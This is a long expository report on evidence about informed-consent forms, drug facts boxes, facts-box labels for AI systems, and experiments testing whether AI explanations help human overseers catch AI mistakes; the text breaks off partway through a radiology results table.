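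Easier language can make a form longer. In *Keep it simple*, a trade report on consent forms, a researcher describes rewriting a form from a 12th- to 16th-grade reading level to a seventh- or eighth-grade level. The new version used larger print, more white space, a question-and-answer layout and a calendar of treatment. It was twice as long as the original, but fewer readers called it too long. People seem to judge a form's length partly by the effort of reading it, which may also explain why, in Emanuel and colleagues' trial, slightly more readers complained about the length of the three-page form than about the 14-page one.

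Layout can affect understanding independently of length and wording. Nishimura and colleagues include a large online experiment in which parents read about a treatment's risks and benefits. About 49% of them understood the figures when they were presented in prose, 45% when they were in tables, and 67% when they were in pictographs, which show numbers as rows of symbols. We therefore can't safely credit the tables for the medium form's success.

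### Who chooses what to leave out?

US rules have required a "concise and focused summary" of key information in consent forms since 2018. *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Toolkit*, a 2025 study of a kit for designing these summaries, reports that there are still few evidence-based recommendations on how to use them. Summaries also carry the same risk as layered notices, since Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that people routinely ignore a standard form when a short summary is attached to it.

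One way to choose what a consent form contains is to ask the people who will use it. Rea (2016), in *Shorter Patient Consent Forms, Video Formats Improve Comprehension*, describes a study by Tamar Krishnamurti and Nichole Argo at Carnegie Mellon University. They gave 118 people with severe asthma different sections of a 17-page form and asked them to select and rank the information they would need to decide whether to join. The researchers then wrote a form with only that information, which was 86% shorter, and made an animated video of it. They randomly assigned another 83 asthma patients to the full form, the short form or the video, and all three groups understood about equally well.

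This result is more promising for very short forms than the one from the FDA template, perhaps because patients had picked the contents. But the trial was small, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of understanding, and the company that paid for it sells services to firms running clinical trials. Relying on patients' preferences also has limits, because people can't ask for information they don't know exists, such as a right to compensation, and they may skip a risk that they would regret not having read about.

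### Does dialogue do more than text?

A written form gives every reader the same explanation, whatever they have misunderstood. In a conversation, a researcher can find the mistake and correct it. That may be why longer discussions improved understanding in the review by Nishimura and colleagues, although better forms did too.

The individual trials are less impressive. In one that Nishimura and colleagues list, British parents scored 69% after ordinary consent and 85% when staff added a structured discussion to a leaflet, but only 21 parents took part. In another, 118 parents of malnourished children in India had either individual counselling or a group discussion with a nurse, and both groups scored 73%. Both groups had talked to someone, so the trial doesn't test whether talking is better than reading.

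START offers weak evidence that text and conversation work best together. In clinics that always posted the form to people before their visit, 86.0% understood randomisation, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. People who have read a form at home can arrive with questions. But the clinics decided whether to post it, so those that did may have been better organised. Adjusting for other differences narrowed the gap to about six points.

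Video is cheaper than staff time and gives everyone the same explanation. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, tested it in a real study of obesity and heart disease at Duke University. They randomly assigned 1,535 people to an 11-page online consent text, either alone or with a 13-minute video that featured a doctor, an actor playing a patient, or an animation. The share who agreed to join ranged from 53% to 62% across the groups, with no significant difference. Those who joined then answered seven comprehension questions. At least five were answered correctly by 87% of those given only the text and by 84% to 87% of those also given a video.

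Gouda and colleagues couldn't test the people who declined to join, some of whom may have given up because they didn't understand. Those who joined had little room to improve their understanding. Still, none of the three videos showed any sign of a benefit, so adding a long video to a text that most people already understand is probably a waste of money.

A video interview had more success. The Greenwall Foundation's *Improving Understanding of Clinical Research Studies* describes a trial at Johns Hopkins University for patients considering five real studies. The trial compared standard consent with a bulleted fact sheet and with a filmed interview in which the lead researcher and a patient discuss the study. A trade report on the trial gives the outcome in its title, *Video results in slightly better informed consent, more satisfaction*. Patients who watched the interview could not ask their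 own questions.

Making people answer questions may be more useful than giving them something to watch. Gouda and colleagues describe an earlier trial for a biobank, which stores samples for medical research. Its researchers explained the biobank either in person or by multimedia, with or without 13 interactive questions, so they could measure the effects of the format and the questions separately. The questions improved understanding. People also understood more after multimedia than after an explanation in person, so a conversation isn't automatically better than a recording.

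*Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) also found a benefit from adding questions, but combined them with other changes. One group read a paper consent form. The other used a tablet that played a short introductory video, displayed the same form and ended with a quiz that gave immediate feedback. Among the 55 patients who took an online test afterwards, the tablet group scored significantly higher. The video and the novelty of the tablet may also have contributed to the difference.

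A quiz can also identify people who have misunderstood while there is still time to help them. Those people then need a better explanation. When parents who failed a quiz on a privacy policy had to review the same policy and try again, most still failed.

### What this means for a refusal letter

A refused loan applicant usually reads the bank's letter alone, as Emanuel and colleagues' participants read their forms, so the letter's wording probably matters more than the START result suggests. She can also refer back to the letter, so it matters less that she remembers it and more that it contains the right facts.

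The bank should first tell the applicant what income and debts it has recorded for her, why it refused her, and how and by when she can appeal. Shortening the explanation is likely to do harm only if it leaves out one of these facts. The bank should then put them in words she already knows, even if that takes more space, because there is better evidence that easier language improves understanding than that brevity does. Cutting repetition and legal padding after that will save her time, but the bank shouldn't expect it to make her understand more. A duty to write automated decisions in plain language would cover only the wording, not which facts the bank has to include.

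Finally, the bank should test the letter on people like her. It could give a few dozen of them a letter with a mistake in it and ask what they would do next. A readability score would take seconds, but it can't measure whether an applicant would notice a wrong income figure or miss the deadline.

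## Why do drug facts boxes help people compare options?

A drug facts box is a one-page table that compares what happened to people who took a drug with what happened to similar people who did not. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth College in the US, developed it because patients rarely see figures for how well a drug works. They and their colleagues found that only 13% of the drug advertisements they checked in popular magazines gave any data on the drug's benefit. A facts box is meant to help readers choose between two courses of action, whereas privacy notices and consent forms mostly tell them what an institution will do. Researchers can therefore test whether people who read a facts box make better choices, as well as whether they understand it.

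### What the box contains

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic drug that some people with depression take on top of an antidepressant. The box begins with what the drug is for (major depression) and who should consider it (adults who are still depressed on an antidepressant alone). Below that is a table with one column for patients who added Abilify and another for patients who added a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

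The rows on benefit show that after six weeks, patients on Abilify had improved by 3 points more than patients on the placebo on a 60-point depression scale, and that an extra 11% had a clinically important response. The rows on harm show that 25% of patients on Abilify had akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% on the placebo, and that an extra 4% gained substantial weight. The box also lists uncommon side effects that can be life-threatening. The figures come mainly from the reviews that FDA staff write before the agency approves a drug. The reviews are public but typically run to hundreds of pages.

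A simpler box shows why both columns are necessary. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, used these figures for children with a middle-ear infection:

| | 100 children who took a placebo | 100 children who took antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Still in pain after 4–7 days | 11 | 9 |
| Hearing still impaired after 4–6 weeks | 40 | 40 |
| Ruptured eardrum | 4 | 1 |
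| Vomiting, diarrhoea, rash or similar | 19 | 26 |

Parents need both columns to see what difference the antibiotics make. Within a week, 91 of 100 treated children were free of pain, but so were 89 of 100 who did not take antibiotics. Vomiting, diarrhoea or rash affected 26 treated children and 19 on a placebo, so the antibiotics account for only about seven of the 26 cases. A parent who saw only the right-hand column might credit the antibiotics with the recoveries and blame them for all 26 cases.

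Both columns give numbers out of 100, so the reader can subtract to find the drug's effect. Antibiotics prevent a ruptured eardrum in 4 − 1 = 3 children out of 100. An advertiser could call the same result a 75% reduction, because 3 is 75% of 4. This relative risk reduction means little to a reader who doesn't know how common the problem is without treatment. Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advertising claim that the cholesterol drug Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Over four years, the risk was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it (their sentence swaps the two groups by mistake), which means 13 fewer strokes for every 1,000 people who took the drug.

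### Did readers choose the better drug?

The FDA's first worry was that ordinary people wouldn't understand the numbers. In an early study of 203 people, 97% could read percentages from the benefit table. In an earlier article also titled *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2007) gave 274 people a table of nine rows and two columns about tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent breast cancer, with no instructions. On average, people answered four of five questions correctly. Most (89%) found the share of women on tamoxifen who had a blood clot, but fewer (71%) could calculate the difference in breast cancer between the two columns. The general public might do worse, since two thirds of the participants came from a public lecture series on medicine or a hospital's centre for shared decision-making.

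The best-known result comes from one of two national randomised trials that the same team published in 2009. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes the first trial, in which everyone saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with invented names and real data. One drug was clearly more effective. A group of 109 people also got a facts box for each drug, while a control group of 122 got the usual small-print page of risks and side effects. Among people with the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the control group. The difference in understanding was larger, with 70% of people with the boxes recognising that the better drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the control group.

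The second trial used a statin and a blood thinner. 72% of people with the boxes correctly identified how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are very large, but the control groups had no figures for benefit and could only guess from the advertisements. The trials therefore show that people will use good numbers if they get them, but not that a table is better than other ways of presenting the same numbers. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest as founders and shareholders of Informulary, a company that produced such boxes.

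Schwartz and Woloshin later ran two more national trials, each with 2,944 people, to improve the design. One compared ways of writing the numbers. The original box gave each result as both a percentage and a frequency, such as "4% (4 in 100)". People understood percentages alone at least as well, and sometimes better, so the designers dropped the frequencies.

The other trial tested whether it helps to tell people what nobody yet knows about a drug. In this trial, both groups saw the drugs' results, but only one also read a sentence or two about the limits of the evidence. Some drugs gain approval because they improve a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as cholesterol that researchers hope will predict something patients care about. Participants chose between a drug that lowered cholesterol and one shown to reduce heart attacks. With a brief explanation of the difference, 71% chose the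 drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% without it. In a second choice, between two equally effective drugs, a short note that the safety of new drugs is less certain raised the share who chose the older one from 34% to 53%.

### Which part of the box helps?

A drug facts box differs from a leaflet in layout, numbers and length, and most early trials changed all three at once. Brick and colleagues changed only the layout, giving 2,305 UK adults the same facts about antibiotics or flu vaccine in either a table or prose. Participants answered 12 questions while the information was still on the screen. Those given the table got 79.6% right, compared with 69.7% for those given prose. The advantage was similar at every level of education.

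In the experiment with parents that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, tables did no better than prose. One possible reason for the difference is the number of figures. The ear-infection box has eight, and a reader of prose has to find the two that belong together before comparing them, while a table puts them side by side.

*Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (Krishnamurti, White and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding figures to a drug information sheet while keeping its layout the same. The drug was mifepristone, which women take to end a pregnancy or manage a miscarriage. The 311 participants read either a one-page patient information sheet that the FDA had proposed for all prescription drugs, the same sheet with figures for risks and benefits, or the manufacturer's leaflet of several pages. The FDA's sheet doesn't have to include the benefits or the size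 of any risk.

| | Manufacturer's leaflet | FDA sheet | FDA sheet with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated ease of reading (out of 5) | 3.63 | 4.21 | 4.25 |
| Questions that all three versions could answer (out of 7) | 5.50 | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| Questions about the size of risks and benefits (out of 3) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 2.74 |

People found the FDA's short sheet easier to read than the leaflet but did not understand it any better. Adding numbers to the sheet raised scores on both the numerical questions and the other seven, without making the sheet seem harder. It isn't clear why the numbers helped with those seven, but readers may have paid closer attention because they had something to weigh.

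A consistent layout has some value even without a comparison of outcomes. In *Randomized Trial of Risk Information Formats in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements*, Aikin, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2011) tested four versions of the small print: plain-language paragraphs taken from the professional label, questions and answers, a summary of highlights, and a "drug facts" panel. They showed one version to each of 300 shopping-mall visitors who had at some time been told they were overweight. Readers of the panel recalled more risks and felt more confident than readers of the paragraphs, and people liked the panel best. However, the panel had the same format as the label on over-the-counter medicines, so its success is not evidence for the Dartmouth box.

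West, Squiers and colleagues (2011) reviewed 52 studies for the FDA in *Quantitative Summary of the Benefits and Risks of Prescription Drugs*. They found that numbers generally gave people more accurate knowledge than words such as "many" or "frequently", but that no table, chart or diagram was consistently better than the others.

The evidence for boxes is also weaker than the number of favourable trials suggests. Brick and colleagues counted 11 earlier experiments. Nine used convenience samples, none had its statistical tests fixed in advance, and all 11 favoured the box, which may mean that less favourable results went unpublished. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, the report of a later pilot trial, notes that a guideline on health information could draw on only two small trials and made no clear recommendation. The trial by Brick and colleagues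 carries more weight because they committed to its design and analysis before collecting the data. It found a real benefit, though a much smaller one than the trials of 2009.

### Weaker results, and effects on choice

Better understanding often left choices unchanged. In the trial by Brick and colleagues, 63.4% of people with the table and 61.3% with the prose would recommend the treatment to a relative, which was not a significant difference. The two groups also felt equally well informed and trusted the information equally. This isn't necessarily a failure, because understanding the figures doesn't always favor one choice. One heartburn drug was clearly better than the other, so anyone who understood the figures had a reason to pick it. But antibiotics for an ear infection prevent a few ruptured eardrums and cause a few more upset stomachs, so two parents who understand this may still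 disagree about whether to use them.

People also forget what they read in a facts box. About six weeks later, those who had seen the table could answer 29.8% of the questions from memory, and those who had read the prose could answer 27.7%. When they saw the material again, the table group scored 12 points higher. An overseer who read a facts box in a training session last month has probably forgotten most of it, so the box should appear alongside the decision.

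Trials of boxes about COVID-19 vaccines had mixed results. *Fact boxes that inform individual decisions* (Rebitschek, Ellermann and colleagues, 2022) first compared two pilot boxes with a standard web page. Before reading, people estimated on average that the chance of catching the disease from close contact was about a third, somewhat above the 5% to 28% supported by the evidence. The boxes lowered the average estimate to about 25%, while the web page barely changed it. Both formats raised intentions to get vaccinated by about the same amount, but the web page also made people more afraid.

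The same team then gave nearly 3,000 people in Germany a simple box, a complex box or no box, and had them rate the vaccine's benefits against its harms before and after. Both boxes improved knowledge, but they affected the ratings differently.

| | Rated the vaccine higher afterwards | Rated it lower | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple box | 24.2% | 16.3% | +7.9 points |
| Complex box | 20.3% | 19.8% | +0.5 points |
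| No box | 18.6% | 14.5% | +4.1 points |

Rebitschek and colleagues emphasize the 7.9-point shift, but a shift about half as large occurred among people who saw no box. The complex box changed more minds than no box did, in both directions. Less educated people remembered less from the simple box than others did (59% compared with 64%), apparently because they skimmed it, so the simplest version may not help the people who most need help.

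All of these choices were hypothetical or only stated intentions. West and colleagues found few studies of what people did with real medicines, and it remains unclear how much a box changes what patients take or doctors prescribe.

### What US regulators did with the idea

In 2009, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously that the agency should require facts boxes in print advertisements and package inserts. The next year, Congress used the Affordable Care Act to ask the FDA to consider them. The FDA commissioned the review by West and colleagues, then announced that it needed at least another three to five years to decide.

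The FDA had some reason to hesitate. Its guidance to drug companies allows less detail on benefits when a result, such as a change on a depression scale, is hard to translate into ordinary practice. Schwartz and Woloshin reply that leaving out the number makes the problem worse, and that the FDA should explain what the number means or admit that the result may not matter to patients. The trial on surrogate outcomes supports them, since a short explanation changed many people's choices.

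In May 2023, the FDA proposed the one-page sheet that Krishnamurti and colleagues later tested (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA proposes long-awaited patient medication information rule*). The sheet adopted the idea of a single standard page but left out the comparison of outcomes. In *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), including Woloshin, criticise US medication guides for still listing harms without the size of the benefit. They recommend showing benefits and harms side by side and leaving cells visibly empty where evidence is missing.

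### A facts box for an AI system

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to flag claims for possible fraud. Of every 1,000 claims, 20 are fraudulent. The system flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 honest claims. Its supplier could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims. Those percentages are shares of the 20 fraudulent and 980 honest claims, but the overseer reviews the 67 flagged claims, of which 49 (73%) are honest.

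A box for this system would begin with the system's purpose (choosing which claims to investigate, not deciding who has committed fraud) and the kinds of claim it suits. The table also needs a comparison, such as spending the same effort on 67 claims picked at random, of which about one (2%) would be fraudulent.

| Out of 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent | Investigate the 67 claims the system flags | Investigate 67 claims at random |
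|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims investigated | 18 | About 1 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 2 | About 19 |
| Honest people investigated | 49 | About 66 |
| Share of investigated people who are honest | 73% | 98% |

An overseer needs to know both that the system is far better than chance and that most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A more useful right-hand column would show the results of the agency's previous method, if anyone had recorded them.

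With this box on the screen, the overseer would expect about one flag in four to be right. The box also helps their manager spot rubber-stamping. An overseer who confirms fraud in 50 of these 67 cases must be wrong about at least 32 people, because only 18 are guilty.

The figures hold only while fraud is as common as it was in the test. If 100 claims in every 1,000 were fraudulent and the system caught the same 90% and wrongly flagged the same 5%, it would flag 90 fraudulent claims and 45 honest ones. Only a third of the flagged claims would be honest. The agency should therefore print the fraud rate on the box and update it.

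The drug trials suggest that the agency should also print the 73% itself, since many readers of the tamoxifen table couldn't calculate a simple difference. It should state separately how many claims the test covered, because some of Brick and colleagues' participants took "out of 100" to mean that the researchers had studied only 100 people. It should also say if the supplier measured a surrogate outcome, such as how often the system agrees with past investigators, instead of how often it finds real fraud.

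However, the overseer can't tell from the box which 18 of the 67 claims are fraudulent. The box discloses facts about the system but doesn't explain any of its decisions.

A flagged claimant can do even less with the box. She could fairly argue that the agency shouldn't stop her payments because of a flag that is usually wrong. But all 67 flagged people would get the same box, so it wouldn't show which entry in her file caused the flag or whether that entry was correct. To prove she is honest, she needs the evidence about her own claim.

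### Labels for medical AI

The closest attempt at a facts box for AI comes from medicine, where a team at Duke University designed Model Facts, a one-page label for a tool that predicts sepsis. The label gives the model's purpose, its performance, the patients it suits and warnings about misuse. No published trial seems to have tested whether clinicians who see the label catch more of a model's mistakes, so the case for it still rests on an analogy with drug facts boxes.

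US rules went further than the evidence, and regulators are now cutting them back. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks and how well it performs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, dropped the requirement in October 2026, and the change takes effect on 28 December. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents its changes as reducing the burden on developers. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected saving at $1.55 billion for the whole package, which also removes 14 certification criteria.

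According to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, ONC also reasoned that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose which tools to buy and check them afterwards. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

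ONC's point about clinicians is a good reason not to expect a doctor on a night shift to read 31 entries, but a weak reason to withhold them from a committee that has time to study them. Regulators, similarly, read privacy policies that customers ignore. ONC's point also doesn't apply to a facts box, which would show the clinician a few outcomes with and without the tool.

*Nonalgorithmic* describes a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and after clinicians reviewed the rest, the total rose to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. They may also have made mistakes, but a reviewer who knew this figure would have good reason to look closely at the next request the AI declined to approve. After 28 December, a hospital that wants its supplier's test results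 will have to ask for them in its contract. It will have figures like those from Texas only if it records how often its own staff overrule the system.

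## Do explanations help overseers catch an AI's mistakes?

In most of the experiments below, explanations made people follow the AI more often or left them no better at catching its errors. An overseer may know that an AI system gets one case in six wrong but not know whether the current case is one of them. Explanations are supposed to help with this, because a weak reason should indicate a wrong answer.

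To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare people's decisions with and without it, keeping the AI's recommendation the same. Comparing against decisions made without any AI would also include the effect of the recommendation itself. Researchers also need separate results for right and wrong recommendations, because overall accuracy can hide a drop in how many of the AI's mistakes people catch.

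### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 people with no medical background to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, once with the AI's prediction and once without. The AI was right about 10 of the 12.

One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. A second group also got a heat map showing which parts of the photograph contributed to the prediction, and a third got similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth got a written rationale. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote these rationales to justify predictions a separate image classifier had already made.

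The table shows how far each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is hard to see in the last column because it averages over 12 cases, and the AI was wrong in only two. For the written rationale, the average is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.6 points. For the bare prediction, it is (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) ÷ 12, or about 4.7. A hospital choosing between the two on average accuracy would pick the rationale, even though its users would miss more of the AI's errors.

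The evidence that rationales make people worse at catching errors is also stronger than the evidence that they raise average accuracy. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the four formats. Wrong advice lowered accuracy more when it came with a rationale than when the prediction appeared alone, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.035).

Most of the harm came from the wrong prediction itself, which lowered people's scores by 14.6 points even when it was shown without an explanation. Adding a rationale lowered them by another 6.5 points, so removing it would undo less than a third of the harm.

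People judging whether photographs showed melanomas or harmless moles were right 75.8% of the time with the AI's help and 69.7% without it. The AI alone was right 83.3% of the time, so people would have scored higher by copying all its answers, but they would then have caught none of its errors. With the AI's help, their accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas and overall accuracy rose by six points, so accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

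In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. The rationale was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can confirm this from the photograph, but probably doesn't know that harmless moles can be lopsided too. People were also bad at telling good rationales from poor ones. When the AI was right, even rationales that dermatologists had rated low in quality helped people more than low-quality heat maps or similar photographs did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the study, that when the AI was wrong, people with rationales were more confident in their wrong answers.

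### Were physicians harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians, who had six years' experience on average, had to name up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without a list of options. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

With the AI's help, the share of physicians' first diagnoses that were correct rose from 11.5% to about 33%. Accuracy rose most with the bare prediction (+25.8 points) and least with the written rationale (+17.7 points), but this difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the formats.

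Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors because they check an explanation against what they already know, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion. They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. This helps support the conclusion because the lay people did a different task from the physicians, so comparing only those two groups would not have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of the task.

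However, the physicians' results are weaker evidence of good oversight than they appear. Unaided, the physicians were right about one photograph in nine, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could spoil. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong one would show no change in accuracy. The physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in a third of cases, although the AI was right in more than three quarters. The right diagnosis was among the three they listed about 60% of the time, so many may have added the AI's suggestion below their own. A reviewer who gives an AI little weight will resist its mistakes without necessarily recognising them. Since the physicians' accuracy stayed about the same when the AI was wrong, they can't have made many productive overrides.

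The rationale did have one clear benefit for physicians: their confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written rationale and 0.08 with no AI (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The benefit remained when the AI was wrong. This could matter a good deal in a clinic, where a physician who is rightly unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. The experiment offered neither option, so it can't show whether physicians would have used them.

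### Does it matter who answers first?

In both parts of the study, some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered the case with that answer hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people or physicians.

Xu and colleagues also counted participants who were right only on cases where the AI was right, whom they call deferential. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants among lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group given written rationales. Xu describes this as particularly strong deference in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his own department, Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI).

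This measure of deference is crude, because each person saw only two or three AI errors. Someone who found those photographs difficult would count as deferential even if they had ignored the AI. The same problem complicates the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). People who are worse at the task are more likely to miss both of the AI's errors, even if they ignore its advice. The order effect is plausible, but this study provides only suggestive evidence for it, and a workplace could test it cheaply.

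### The 12.4-point loss

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports another medical experiment, in which explanations lowered the accuracy of those it calls competent physicians by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. This seems to contradict the idea that expertise protects people, but the participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years, recruited through one Chinese teaching hospital.

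Each student worked through 15 written cases from a bank of exam questions. For each case, they divided 100 points among five medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be right, then did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time. Half the students got the advice with an explanation and half without. Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of points on the correct medicine.

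| | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| AI wrong, student's first answer right | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |

The overall loss of 4.9 points is credible for people still learning medicine, because Khanna and colleagues assigned students at random, registered the experiment in advance and paid for accurate answers, and every case had a single correct treatment.

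The 12.4-point figure deserves much less weight. It comes from an exploratory analysis of students who were relatively competent and appropriately unsure of themselves, and it wasn't among the five hypotheses the experiment was designed to test. Dividing participants by several traits tends to produce some large differences by chance. We can conclude little about practising physicians until someone repeats the result with them.

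The last row of the table is more useful for judging oversight, because these students already had the right answer and only had to keep it. Even without an explanation, wrong advice from the AI led them to put only about a third of their points on the correct medicine. With an explanation, the share fell to about a fifth.

The experiment also varied whether the AI named one medicine or gave probabilities for two, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities without an explanation did best, putting 18.2% of their points on the correct medicine. Adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit of showing that the AI was unsure, reducing this share to 11.6%, close to the 10.4% for students who saw one medicine and no explanation.

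A similar comparison by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues gave less certain results. People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. In August 2026, they posted a revision reporting that the differences in error-catching between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

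### Screening proposals for a health competition

Many overseers make decisions that have no established correct answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied one such decision at MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions to fund technology for social problems. They asked 228 people to decide whether 48 real proposals on global health should go forward to the next round. The participants were 72 experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 others, mostly university students.

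The screeners made 3,002 decisions, and each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, or a recommendation with a written rationale. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal.

GPT-4 could recommend rejecting a proposal for a factual reason, such as the lack of a prototype, or for a reason that required judgement, such as the proposal not being good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often screeners made the decision that GPT-4 recommended. Screeners in the first column had not seen its recommendation, so their figures show how often they would have agreed anyway.

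| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on grounds of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale made a clear difference only to rejections based on judgement, raising agreement with them by another 12 points. These were also the recommendations that people working alone were least likely to share. Experts were as easily swayed as everyone else, unlike the physicians in the dermatology study. This may be because experts can check a diagnosis against medical knowledge but have no similar standard for judging whether a proposal is promising.

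Agreeing with the AI more often is an improvement only if its recommendations are correct, and agreement alone doesn't show that they are. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the 2024 paper, called recommendations with rationales particularly effective because screeners followed them more. The researchers had set GPT-4's threshold to reject more than half the proposals, in line with the organisers' aims, and they acknowledge that the exact threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

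Lane and colleagues measured quality using ratings from outside judges. Without AI, the proposals that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 points with bare recommendations and 0.31 with rationales. For feasibility, the gap was slightly larger with rationales (0.44) than with bare recommendations (0.42). Both kinds of advice therefore helped screeners choose, and the differences between them were small.

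Later versions of the paper are less favourable to explanations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, still found that both kinds of advice were better than no AI, but recommendations with rationales did no better than recommendations alone. In the newest version, which Wright describes, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions.

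The newest version also reports the two kinds of mistake separately. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, the researchers compared each decision with the verdict of four experts. With rationales, screeners let through fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but turned down substantially more that the experts wanted to advance. The same pattern in lending would mean fewer bad loans but more good applicants refused. A bank might accept that, but the applicants it wrongly refused would have lost some of the protection a human reviewer was meant to give them.

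The exact size of the harm is unsettled because the findings on rationales changed between versions. But no version found better decisions overall with rationales than with the recommendation alone.

The 2024 paper's estimates don't support its suggestion that screeners who engaged more deeply with a proposal, as measured by mouse clicks, were readier to overrule a factual rejection that came with a rationale. Without AI, people who clicked more were much more likely to reject these proposals. With rationales, this tendency was weaker but still present, so people who clicked more overruled GPT-4 slightly less often, if anything. Clicks are also a poor measure of scrutiny, because someone may click around a page to find support for a decision they have already made.

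### Can a better format help?

The most encouraging result comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists, with nearly 14 years' experience on average, to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

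| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
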